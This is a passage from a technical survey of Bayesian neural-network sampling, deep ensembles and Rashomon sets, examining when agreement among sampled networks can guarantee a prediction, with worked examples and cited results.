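The errors add up over the weights. Suppose the posterior for each of a million weights is an independent Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and each trajectory is just long enough to forget its starting point. With a step size of 0.2, the sampler accepts fewer than one in a million proposals. It accepts about 21 percent with a step size of 0.1 and about 75 percent with 0.05. Real posteriors are harder to sample, because the narrowest direction limits the step size for all the others. Every step also requires computing the slope of U, which takes a pass through all the training data.

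Smaller steps don't help the particle leave a valley. In the example, to get from (1, 1) to the branch where both weights are negative, it has to climb to a height of at least 50, the value of U at the origin. It starts at height 1, so it needs a kinetic energy of at least 49. With two weights, a random momentum gives it that much with probability e^(−49), or about 5 in 10²².

Missing the other branch doesn't matter here because its networks compute the same functions. It would matter if they gave different predictions.

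### Langevin dynamics with batches of data

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is much cheaper per step. It resembles ordinary training with noise added:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples and use it to estimate the gradient g of the log posterior, scaling up the batch's contribution to stand for the whole dataset.
2. Change the weights by (ε/2)g, where ε is the step size.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance ε to each weight.
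4. Repeat, and keep the settings visited after an initial period.

The right amount of noise keeps the weights moving instead of settling near a minimum, and they spend more time where the posterior is high. But the method has no accept-or-reject step to correct errors, so the samples come from a slightly different distribution. The bias disappears in the long run if ε shrinks toward zero, but *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang, 2025) notes that people often keep ε fixed.

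The randomness of the batches adds to the error. Suppose a model has a single weight, which estimates the average of 50,000 numbers from batches of 500. In units where the posterior variance is 1, the noise in g has a variance of 100. With ε = 0.04, the samples have a variance of about 2, twice the correct value. Reducing ε to 0.0004 brings the error down to about 1 percent, but the walk then needs 100 times as many steps before its position no longer depends on where it started.

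In real networks, batch noise also differs between directions and between places in weight space. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), Sommer, Diao and colleagues measured the effect on ten-dimensional distributions with known answers. On one of them, SGLD had a squared bias of 0.033 when the noise was equally strong in all directions, and 0.328 when its strength varied from place to place. A sampler using exact gradients had a squared bias of 0.0001.

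Many practical versions take larger steps for weights whose recent gradients have been small, as the training algorithms RMSProp and Adam do. This introduces another bias, because the walk takes larger steps in flat regions and so spends too little time there. A correction term would fix this, but Rajpal and colleagues say it requires too much computation for large networks, and the popular versions omit it.

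SGLD can also diverge. In the example with U(a, b), suppose the walk reaches (10, 10) with ε = 0.001. The slope there is so steep that the next step takes both weights to about −40, and the one after that to about 3,000. With a smaller ε, the walk can still diverge, but only from points further out.

### Local success without a global guarantee

Proofs that SGLD converges to the posterior usually assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that standard forms of this assumption fail for deep linear networks with more than one layer, because the loss is a polynomial of too high a degree. They also cite a proof that the full-data version of the algorithm diverges if the gradient grows any faster. They therefore propose judging samplers by how well they explore the region around one trained network.

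One benchmark tests five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. These networks have a known local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss tolerance is tightened. Each sampler started at a perfect solution and estimated the coefficient from the losses along its path. All five could get the average right at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. The versions with RMSProp and Adam scaling worked over a wider range of step sizes.

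The samplers without the correction term did best, apparently because stability mattered more in these tests than the bias caused by leaving it out. The bias remained, since both versions systematically overestimated the coefficient at some types of solution. Estimating the coefficient well also doesn't show that a sampler samples fairly, because it could get the average loss right while over-representing some of the functions nearby.

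A small language model was also tested, but it had no known answer to compare the estimates with. The RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent estimates there, and it failed visibly when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning. Hitchcock and Hoogland say no theory yet explains why local sampling works as well as it does.

### Fitting a simple distribution instead

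Two methods reduce computation by replacing the posterior with a distribution that is easy to sample. The first, the Laplace approximation, fits a Gaussian around a single trained network, narrow in directions where U curves steeply and wide where it is nearly flat.

For f(x) = abx, the posterior peaks close to (1, 1). It is flattest there in the direction that increases one weight and decreases the other, where the Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 0.71. A typical sample is therefore (1.5, 0.5). The product of these weights is 0.75, although the product that fits the data is 1, with an error of about 0.1. The sample fits poorly because the Gaussian extends in a straight line, while the weights that fit the data follow the hyperbola ab = 1.

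Variational inference chooses a family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021) describes the common case, fitting a Gaussian by minimizing the KL divergence. To save computation, people often use a separate Gaussian for each weight. Such a distribution can't represent that b must fall when a rises. Even if the posterior near (1, 1) were exactly the Laplace Gaussian, in which each weight has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best-fitting pair of separate Gaussians would have standard deviations of only 0.1. The samples would all fit reasonably well but greatly understate how much the weights can vary.

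A mixture of several Gaussians can cover several modes. In *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026) prove that the error of such a mixture falls in proportion to 1/√n as the amount of data n grows. They assume a finite number of minima, each curving upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Most neural networks don't meet this condition. In the example, moving along the hyperbola changes no prediction, so all the curvature in that direction comes from the prior, however much data there is.

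### When finding a solution is easier than sampling one

Training a network finds one good setting of its weights. Sampling from the posterior may be a fundamentally different task, not just one that needs more computation. El Alaoui and Gamarnik (2024) give strong evidence of this for one simple model in *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*.

The model has n weights, each +1 or −1, and m random constraints. Each constraint is a vector g of n random numbers, and the weighted sum of its entries must lie between −κ√n and κ√n. In the binary perceptrons discussed earlier, the sum had to be on one side of a threshold instead. With κ = 1, a random choice of weights satisfies any one constraint about 68 percent of the time. With 1,000 weights, there are about 10²¹⁸ solutions on average for 500 constraints, and solutions exist up to about 1,800 constraints.

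Nearly all of these solutions are isolated, meaning that reaching the nearest other solution requires flipping a fixed fraction of the weights. Even so, fast algorithms can find a solution if there are few enough constraints per weight.

El Alaoui and Gamarnik prove that two classes of algorithm cannot sample fairly from the solutions, however few constraints there are per weight. The first is stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the constraints do. This class includes methods that choose the weights one at a time from estimated probabilities, and samplers based on diffusion (the technique behind many image generators), provided their internal estimates change smoothly with the input. The second is Boolean circuits of limited size with few layers of logic gates.

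For stable algorithms, the argument goes as follows:

1. Draw a solution fairly, then change all the random numbers very slightly.
2. With so many constraints, the old solution almost certainly violates at least one of the new ones.
3. Because the old solution was isolated, there is almost certainly no replacement nearby. Nearly all the solutions to the new problem are far from it.
4. A fair sampler's output would therefore have to move far when the constraints change slightly, but a stable algorithm's output can't.

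This proof does not cover ordinary MCMC, which has a more basic problem. A walk that flips one weight at a time and accepts only solutions can never leave an isolated solution. The walk could instead pass through settings that violate some constraints, as in simulated annealing, which gradually becomes stricter. El Alaoui and Gamarnik believe this would take exponentially long and that no polynomial-time sampler exists. They add that proving no such sampler exists is out of reach, since it would also settle a major open question in complexity theory.

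The result suggests that the solutions fast algorithms find are highly unusual. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) confirm this for stable algorithms on the one-sided perceptron in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*. They prove that such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 84 percent, and that if it almost always finds some solution, it almost never finds an isolated one. However, it is still a conjecture that most solutions in the one-sided model are isolated.

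None of this proves that sampling is hard for deep networks. The perceptron has a single unit, two-valued weights and random constraints with no pattern to learn. Deep networks have continuous weights, and researchers have connected separately trained ones by paths of low loss. But training a network successfully is not enough to show that drawing a fair sample is feasible.

### Whether the chains agree

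To look for signs that a sampler has not converged, researchers run several walks, called chains, from different starting points and compare them. The usual measure, R̂ (R-hat), compares the spread of the pooled samples with the spread within each chain. It is close to 1 if the chains look alike, and larger if they have settled in different places.

R̂ depends on which quantity it is computed for. In the example with two branches, suppose one chain explores the positive branch and another the negative one. For the weight a, R̂ is about 3.4, which indicates that the chains have not mixed at all. For the prediction ab, R̂ is close to 1 because both chains predict about 1 with the same small error.

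In the most ambitious test of this kind, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC with exact gradients on modern architectures. They used 512 TPUs (Google's chips for machine learning) and the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the training data. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. R̂ was also low for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were not all sampling the same distribution over weights.

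Some of those large values could come from harmless symmetries, as the two branches show, but they could also mean that the chains spent the wrong proportion of time in regions that compute different functions. Good agreement on predictions does not rule this out, since all the chains could share the same bias or miss the same region. In *Position*, which argues for wider use of sampling, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) call weight-based diagnostics uninformative for such networks, warn that prediction-based ones can also mislead, and consider a better test an open problem.

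The sampled networks predicted better than ordinarily trained networks and ensembles of separately trained networks, but they did poorly when the test data differed from the training data. Later work by the same group traced part of this failure to pixels that are blank in every training image of a digit. A correct sampler draws the weights attached to these pixels from the prior. These random weights corrupt the predictions when noise appears in the pixels, but a unanimity check should detect the resulting disagreement between networks.

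### Sampling at about the cost of training

Making 60 million passes through the data is impractical for ordinary applications. Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling no longer needs anywhere near that many. Researchers first train several networks in the usual way, then start a chain from each. Recent comparisons show that the sampling takes about as long as the training, where it used to take 10 or 100 times as long.

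These methods mostly omit the accept-or-reject step. Sommer and Rügamer argue that in large networks the step leads to so many rejections that few useful samples remain. They expect that, with small enough steps, omitting the correction causes less error than a poor starting point and too few samples do.

They collected these results from recent studies, including the one by Sommer and colleagues:

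| Network and task | Weights sampled | Measure | Rival method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log probability of the correct label | −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 |
| | | Accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Log probability of the correct label | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
| | | Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Log probability of the correct label | −0.56 (weight averaging) | −0.31 |
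| | | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, a language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar inputs (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |
| | | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

Accuracy hardly changed where the table reports it, but the predicted probabilities matched the actual outcomes better. For the vision transformer, the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct label rose from about 37 to 46 percent. The results for the last two networks are weaker evidence about sampling itself, because the competing method in each case produces a single network, and averaging the predictions of many networks often helps however one obtains them. For Llama 3, the chain also kept about 97 percent of the weights fixed, so it could not reach networks that fit the data but differ in those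 weights.

Making predictions is still slow, because every sampled network has to process each new input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this can take up to 1,000 times as long as using one network, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. They suggest compressing the samples into a smaller set. This could preserve the average prediction but discard the rare networks that disagree with it.

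### Good predictions without convergence

In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (October 2026), Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues measured both convergence and prediction on the same two networks, which predicted house prices and had 752 and 5,852 parameters. They started four chains from four trained networks in different modes and checked whether the chains agreed on the noise level and the test error.

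They compared three main samplers. NUTS is a version of HMC that chooses the length of each trajectory automatically. ZigZag moves every weight at constant speed and reverses the direction of one weight at random times, more often when the movement is making the fit worse. Boomerang moves along ellipses around a Gaussian fitted to the starting network.

All three samplers converged on the small network. On the larger one, NUTS also converged. The ZigZag chains agreed with one another but moved so slowly that 4,000 samples per chain gave only as much information about the measured quantities as 70 to 170 independent samples. The Boomerang chains stayed close to where they started. Arnstad and colleagues explain that the starting networks overfitted the data and so underestimated the noise, which made the fitted Gaussians too narrow and kept the chains in small orbits.

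This failure was not visible in the test error. On the larger network, in shorter runs, the average error was 2.75 for Boomerang and 2.73 for NUTS, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty. The failure showed more clearly in the intervals that should have contained 90 percent of the true prices, which contained 82 percent for Boomerang and 89 percent for NUTS. Even with ZigZag, the test error settled before the noise level did.

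The improved predictions that Sommer and Rügamer report are good evidence that sampling is useful, but only weak evidence that the samples cover the posterior. They accept that nobody can guarantee convergence in a large network with a realistic amount of computation. They claim that sampling gives a better approximation than rival methods, which may be enough for forecasting.

Estimating a share, such as "60 percent of the fitting networks give plus", requires sampling each region in proportion to how much of the posterior it contains. If each chain stays near the network where it started, the proportions in the sample depend on where training happened to end. Suppose two regions fit equally well, but one is 10 percent wider in each of 1,000 directions. The wider region contains about 10⁴¹ times as much of the posterior, but running one chain in each region would count them equally. Correcting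 the proportions would require the volumes of the two regions, which are themselves hard to estimate. The wrong proportions can be an advantage for finding disagreement, however. A fair sample would almost never include a network from the narrower region, but a chain that starts there shows what its networks predict.

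## Ensembles and deliberate searches for networks that disagree

The samplers that work best on large networks start a chain from each of several trained networks. Much of the variety in their samples therefore comes from the separate training runs. A simpler method skips the chains and compares the trained networks directly.

### Training the same network several times

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the usual recipe:

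1. Give each of M copies of a network its own random starting weights. They recommend M = 5.
2. Train each copy separately on all the data, presenting the examples in a different random order.
3. For a new input, average the probabilities that the copies predict. The spread among the copies shows how much they disagree.

Ensembles of decision trees often train each member on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles of neural networks worse. A resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, and the random starts already made the networks differ. Training each network on all the data also suits a search of the low-loss set, since every network in that set has to fit every example.

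Saving one network at several points during training takes less computation than training several networks from separate starts, but Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that it gives much less variety. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ran them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten categories. They then compared the predictions of five networks at a time, using a measure that is zero when all predictions are identical. The average was 0.384 for separate starts, 0.153 for points along one run, and 0.034 for samples from a simple Gaussian fitted around one run. A sampler designed to move between modes also produced less variety than separate starts.

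Networks trained from separate starts still share a lot of behavior. If two networks each got 90 percent of CIFAR-10 right and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 19 percent of images. Fort and colleagues found that real pairs disagree less than they would if their errors were unrelated.

### What an ensemble samples

An ensemble samples the networks that its training procedure reaches. In a small example based on the parable of the tanks, a model has two inputs. The first is 1 for a Soviet tank and 0 for an American one, and the second is 1 for a sunny photograph and 0 for a cloudy one. The model outputs w₁ times the first input plus w₂ times the second. The training data contain only Soviet tanks in sunshine, with target 1, and American tanks under cloud, with target 0. Every setting with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 0), which uses only the tank type,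 and (0, 1), which uses only the brightness.

Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. If the starting weights have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the trained weights cluster around (0.5, 0.5), with a standard deviation of about 0.07. For an American tank in sunshine, nearly every copy outputs something between 0.35 and 0.65. The correct rule outputs 0, and only about one copy in a trillion would get that low.

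For this linear model, the ensemble is a fair sample from a posterior whose prior is the distribution of starting weights. Ensembles of deep networks have no such guarantee, and Peleg and Hein's finding that training reaches an unusually accurate subset of the networks that fit the data is evidence that they are not fair samples. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, says deep ensembles lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods. It also describes a partial remedy, which pulls each copy toward its own random draw from the prior so that the ensemble approximates the posterior. Five copies are still common, because computation grows in proportion to the number of copies and each extra copy helps less than the last.

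### Errors that all the copies share

Liu, Chiotellis and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks*, use the term "samplable version space" for the part of the version space that training reaches. On four image collections, they trained 20 networks from scratch each time they added labels. Networks can fit any labeling of such a collection, so the full version space includes a network that labels every image correctly. The samplable version space hardly ever included one, because all 20 networks gave the same wrong label to some images.

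In their results, networks trained with 400 randomly chosen MNIST labels got about 6.5 percent of test images wrong, but two of them disagreed on only 2.9 percent on average. A typical pair must therefore have given the same wrong answer on at least 3.6 percent of the images, more than half of each network's errors.

The enumeration algorithm is safe because the true hypothesis starts in the version space and never leaves. Here the correct labeling starts outside the sampled set, and new labels both shrink the set and move it toward that labeling. This may be one reason strategies that work for an exact version space can fail. Liu and colleagues tried a strategy that, like Zhou's for the binary perceptron, splits the remaining candidates in half. They asked for labels for the photographs of house numbers on which the 20 networks were most divided. After 3,000 labels, accuracy was 63 percent,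 compared with 86 percent for randomly chosen images. They say the strategy failed mainly because removing many hypotheses can still leave ones that are far apart. Choosing images to reduce the average disagreement between the remaining networks worked slightly better than random choice.

### Equal test scores, different behavior

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also adapted a larger pretrained network, BiT, to ImageNet 30 times. They then tested the networks on deliberately degraded images and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.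 The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test, and a copy's score there barely predicted its score on degraded images. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 16 percent of ordinary images and 51 percent of ObjectNet images. They agreed on the other 49 percent of ObjectNet, but both can be right on at most 26 percent, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 23 percent. D'Amour and colleagues describe retraining with small changes as a conservative test, which can reveal underspecification but does not explore all the near-optimal models.

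Retrained networks can disagree widely even when very little varies between training runs. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 networks for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four architectures, plus 500 more to study the effect of size. The networks in each group started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer. The share of images with conflicting predictions ranged from 1.2 percent, for blood cells with one architecture, to 50 percent, for breast ultrasound with another.

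It is less clear that the networks were equally good. Lockfisch and colleagues first compared confidence intervals for accuracy, and could distinguish only two networks from the best in their group. But the breast ultrasound dataset has only 156 test images, so its intervals were wide, and one group's accuracies on it differed by up to 16 points. A second, stricter test compared the networks image by image. For one architecture on abdominal scans, only 12 percent of the other networks were indistinguishable from the best on the test set. Some of the conflicts may therefore come from networks that are worse.

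A larger network reduced the conflicts when it was also more accurate. On breast ultrasound, a larger version of one architecture raised accuracy by 4.4 points and the share of images on which all copies agreed by 12.8 points. On chest X-rays, where accuracy did not improve, that share hardly changed. For some images, every copy gave the same wrong diagnosis, so comparing the copies could not reveal the error.

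To find out which kind of randomness matters most, Apicella and colleagues varied one source at a time in pools of 100 networks: the starting weights, the order of the examples, or dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. On three datasets without photographs, such as measurements of spoken letters, varying the starting weights often put the fewest networks within the tolerance but produced the most disagreement. Varying the order or the dropout generally gave larger sets whose predictions agreed more. The number of near-best networks therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much they disagree. On photographs, the three sources differed much less.

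Networks that gave an input the same label sometimes relied on different features, according to several methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to the label. Such networks may give different labels for inputs where those features no longer occur together.

### One dissenting network is enough

Two low-loss networks that give different outputs for an input x prove that low-loss networks don't all agree on x. This holds even if the search that found them was biased, so researchers can search for disagreement directly. Such a search can find a pair that thousands of unbiased samples would miss.

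However many networks agree, their agreement cannot prove that every network that fits the data agrees unless something more is known about the set of such networks. For the translation models, linearity and convexity made two random solutions enough. A hundred training runs that agree are mainly evidence about what another run of the same procedure would predict.

*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) describes retraining from random starts and discarding networks outside the tolerance as the most common way to approximate a Rashomon set. Other methods use less compute or search more directly for networks that disagree.

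### Dropout after training

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) replaces most of the training runs with random changes to one trained network:

1. Train a network once.
2. Set a random selection of its weights to zero, or multiply each weight by a random number close to 1.
3. Measure the loss of the altered network, and keep it if the loss is within the tolerance.
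4. Return to the original weights and repeat.

Altering a trained model with dropout was 20 to 5,000 times faster than methods such as retraining. The dropout rate p controls how far the loss rises. In linear regression with unrelated, normalized inputs, setting each weight to zero with probability p gives a higher summed squared error, on average, than multiplying every weight by 1 − p. The difference is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared weights. A small p therefore keeps most of the altered models within the tolerance.

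Dropout finds many variants of one network but may miss networks that solve the task differently. In the tank example, setting either weight of (0.5, 0.5) to zero gives a Soviet tank in sunshine an output of 0.5 instead of the target of 1, so neither change produces any of the infinitely many other perfect fits. Fort and colleagues found that networks produced by dropout made predictions similar to those of the training run they came from, and did not resemble separately trained networks.

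The number of draws also affects the results. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) started with networks trained to imitate another model's predictions on census data, and drew 5,000 altered networks at each of ten dropout rates. In one task, at dropout rates of up to 3 percent, at least one altered network contradicted the original network's prediction for between 40 and 100 percent of people. But each altered network differed from the original on at most a tiny share of people. Both can be true because 1,000 networks that each differ on a separate 0.1 percent of people can together contradict the original on everyone.

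Because a search finds only part of the Rashomon set, the 2024 dropout paper treats its estimates as lower bounds and rates a search as better if it finds more disagreement. This approach is right for measures that count an input as soon as two acceptable networks differ on it. But a search can overestimate or underestimate the average disagreement between pairs of networks, because it may find a disproportionate number of unusual ones.

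### Changing the weights to flip one prediction

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, use a more direct search, called adversarial weight perturbation:

1. Choose an input x and a category k.
2. Starting from a trained network, change the weights in small steps that raise the score for k at x.
3. Stop when the loss reaches the tolerance, and record the prediction for x.
4. Go back to the trained network and repeat for the other categories.

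If the label at x changes, the original network and the new one disagree there, which proves that the set is not unanimous at x. The search can find networks that ordinary training would almost never produce, because ordinary training does not favor unusual answers at x. But the search moves downhill from one starting network, so it can get stuck or miss a network that disagrees in a distant region. It also has to start again for every input, so 10,000 images in ten categories require up to 100,000 searches.

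Hsu and Calmon prove that, with c categories, at most c networks are needed to capture the full spread of scores at an input x, however large the Rashomon set is. With two categories, these are the networks that give the highest and lowest probability of plus. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find them.

Rashomon capacity measures the spread of the networks' predicted probabilities. It ranges from 1, when all the networks give the same probabilities, to c, the number of categories, when every category has a network that is certain of it. It equals 2^C, where C is the weighted average KL divergence (in bits) of the networks' predictions from the single distribution that minimizes this average. The weights are chosen to make C as large as possible. If two networks give "plus" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the capacity is about 1.44. If they give 0.49 and 0.51, it is about 1.0002. The networks'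 labels differ in both cases, so a count of conflicting labels treats the cases alike.

### Changing only the final layer

Another method fixes all the layers except the last. The fixed layers turn each input into a list of features, and the last layer is a linear model of those features, so some of the exact results for linear models apply again. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Donnelly and colleagues as an example.

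For squared error with a penalty λ on the squared weights, the final-layer weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid centered on the best weights w*. If the rows of X are the training features, the possible outputs for an input with features φ run from the lower to the upper value of

w*·φ ± √(ε · φᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹φ).

In the tank example, suppose that the fixed layers report tank type and brightness, there are 100 photographs of Soviet tanks in sunshine, and λ and ε are both 1. The best weights are just below (0.5, 0.5). Across the set, the outputs for a Soviet tank in sunshine range only from 0.90 to 1.09, while those for an American tank in sunshine range from −0.21 to 1.21. The set contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the ensemble of random starts almost never reached.

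The formula determines exactly whether all the networks agree, but only among networks that share the fixed layers. If those layers encode brightness but not the shape of the tank, every final layer must rely on brightness, and the correct rule is not in the set. Feng and colleagues argue that changing the final layer, using new random seeds, and applying dropout all usually produce local variation and leave the underlying reasoning much the same.

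### Training networks to disagree

A search can also reward disagreement during training. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn use unlabeled inputs for this purpose:

1. Train several classifiers to fit the labeled examples.
2. At the same time, reward them for giving different predictions on the unlabeled inputs.
3. Use a small amount of further information, such as a few new labels, to choose between them.

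If the unlabeled photographs include American tanks in sunshine, two classifiers can disagree by having one use the tank and the other use the brightness. Labeling one of those photographs can then show which classifier is wrong. But if the unlabeled photographs again show Soviet tanks only in sunshine, the reward for disagreeing does not separate those two rules. The classifiers may also disagree in a way unrelated to tanks or brightness.

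Feng and colleagues reward differences in reasoning instead. Their networks first predict concepts a person can understand, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and then use them to predict the species. The networks share a large pretrained part that stays fixed, and each has small trainable additions. Training them together reduces the largest species error and the largest concept error, while rewarding differences between the networks' concept predictions. These networks were more diverse than those from baselines such as random starts and dropout, and training them took little more memory than training a single network. But the search covers only networks that the small additions can produce, and two networks can use different concepts and still give the same label.

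If a network has enough hidden units to fit any label for a new input along with the training data, a thorough enough search would find networks that disagree about every new input, even a photograph almost identical to one in the training data. To separate doubtful inputs from ordinary ones, the search has to reject some networks that fit the training data, for example those with large weights or poor accuracy on held-out data. Whether it finds disagreement then depends on which networks it rejects as well as on the training data.

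## What agreement among a sample of networks can guarantee

The single ReLU unit that mapped 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 left some agreement, because every solution output 0 at negative inputs. A second unit is enough to remove it. Take the network

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + a₂·max(0, w₂x + b₂)

with the same two examples, and choose any new input z and any number y. Some setting of the weights fits both examples and outputs y at z:

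| New input | A fitting network that outputs y there |
|---|---|
| z below 0 | max(0, x) + c·max(0, −x), with c = −y/z |
| z between 0 and 1 | c·max(0, x) + d·max(0, x − z), with c = y/z and d = (1 − c)/(1 − z) |
| z above 1 | max(0, x) + c·max(0, x − 1), with c = (y − z)/(z − 1) |

For example, the network max(0, x) − 7·max(0, x − 1) outputs 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1 and −5 at x = 2. The networks that fit the data all agree only at the two training inputs, x = 0 and x = 1.

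### Three spare units

More data doesn't restore agreement if the network has a few hidden units to spare. Suppose a network with one hidden layer fits all the training examples, and z is a new input. Three extra units can change the output at z without affecting any training output:

1. Pick a direction along which z has a different position from every training input. Almost any direction works.
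2. Let t be an input's position along that direction, measured from z, in units small enough that every training input has t ≤ −1 or t ≥ 1.
3. Add c · [max(0, t + 1) − 2·max(0, t) + max(0, t − 1)] to the output. This is a narrow spike that equals c at z and zero at every training input.

Since c can be any number, the networks that fit the data disagree at every new input, unless fitting the data takes nearly all of the available units. In a deeper network, one spare unit in each later layer can carry the spike to the output.

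Research on memorization leads to the same conclusion, because even fairly small networks can fit any labels on the training inputs and one new input. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, cite a proof that 2N + d weights are enough to fit any labels on N inputs of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and one new image, that is about 103,000 weights. Deeper networks can be even smaller. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, proved that about √N hidden units are enough for most datasets in a three-layer network. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a very deep network that needs only about √N weights, ignoring logarithmic factors.

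That last construction needs extremely precise weights. Arbitrary yes-or-no labels for 50,000 inputs contain 50,000 bits, so 224 weights must each store about 224 bits. With 16-bit weights, at least 3,125 are necessary. This is still far fewer than the millions of weights in an ordinary image network, so exact unanimity may hold almost nowhere outside the training data. Being close to a training example also does little to guarantee agreement, because the network size needed in Yang and Yang's construction grows only logarithmically as the distance between inputs shrinks.

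A useful rule therefore has to exclude some fitting networks or assign them low probability. Spikes close to a training input require large weights, so a prior that favors small weights makes them improbable, though a Gaussian prior never makes them impossible. We can then ask how much of the posterior probability belongs to networks that disagree, rather than whether any fitting network does.

### What an agreeing sample rules out

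Suppose that networks with a total posterior probability of p disagree with the rest about a new input. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, so k independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.01, a sample of 100 networks includes none of them 37 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 percent requires a sample of 299.

We can also turn the calculation around. If all k networks agree, we can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a dissenting share above 1 − 0.05^(1/k):

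| Networks that all agree | Dissenting share ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | above 45% |
| 20 | above 14% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 299 | above 1% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |

Five copies, a common size for an ensemble, provide very little assurance on this measure.

A small share of dissenting networks matters only if one of them might be correct. If the prior is accurate, the correct network is like one more draw from the posterior. If a share p of the posterior dissents on an input, the probability that k sampled networks agree and the correct one differs is then about p(1 − p)^k, which is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). For 100 networks, this probability is at most about 0.37 percent. That may be good enough for sorting photographs, but over a million inputs it allows up to about 3,700 unanimous mistakes, whereas KWIK learning allows none.

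The formula also assumes that the input was fixed before anyone drew the sample. Someone who knows the sampled networks can look for an input on which they are all wrong. For a million inputs fixed in advance, 1,673 networks are enough to include, with 95 percent confidence, at least one dissenter on every input where 1 percent or more of networks dissent. This guarantee does not hold against an adversary who can choose from unlimited inputs after seeing the networks.

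The samples must also be independent. In the experiment by Arnstad and colleagues, 4,000 samples from a slow-moving chain were equivalent to as few as 70 independent ones. If all 4,000 agreed, that would rule out only a dissenting share above about 4 percent, whereas agreement among 4,000 independent samples would rule out any share above 0.075 percent.

Finally, the sample must come from the right distribution. Separate training runs sample only the networks that training tends to reach. In the linear version of the tank example, only about one run in a trillion came close to the correct rule.

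### Imitating a person and asking when unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use the posterior to decide which hypotheses need to agree. Their program imitates a person, the demonstrator, and can ask that person to take over at any step:

1. Keep a posterior over models of how the demonstrator chooses actions, and rank the models by their posterior probability.
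2. Keep a model in the leading set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to act.

For example, if one leading model assigns a 70 percent probability to the demonstrator turning left and another assigns 60 percent, the imitator turns left 60 percent of the time, turns right 30 percent of the time, and asks for help the remaining 10 percent.

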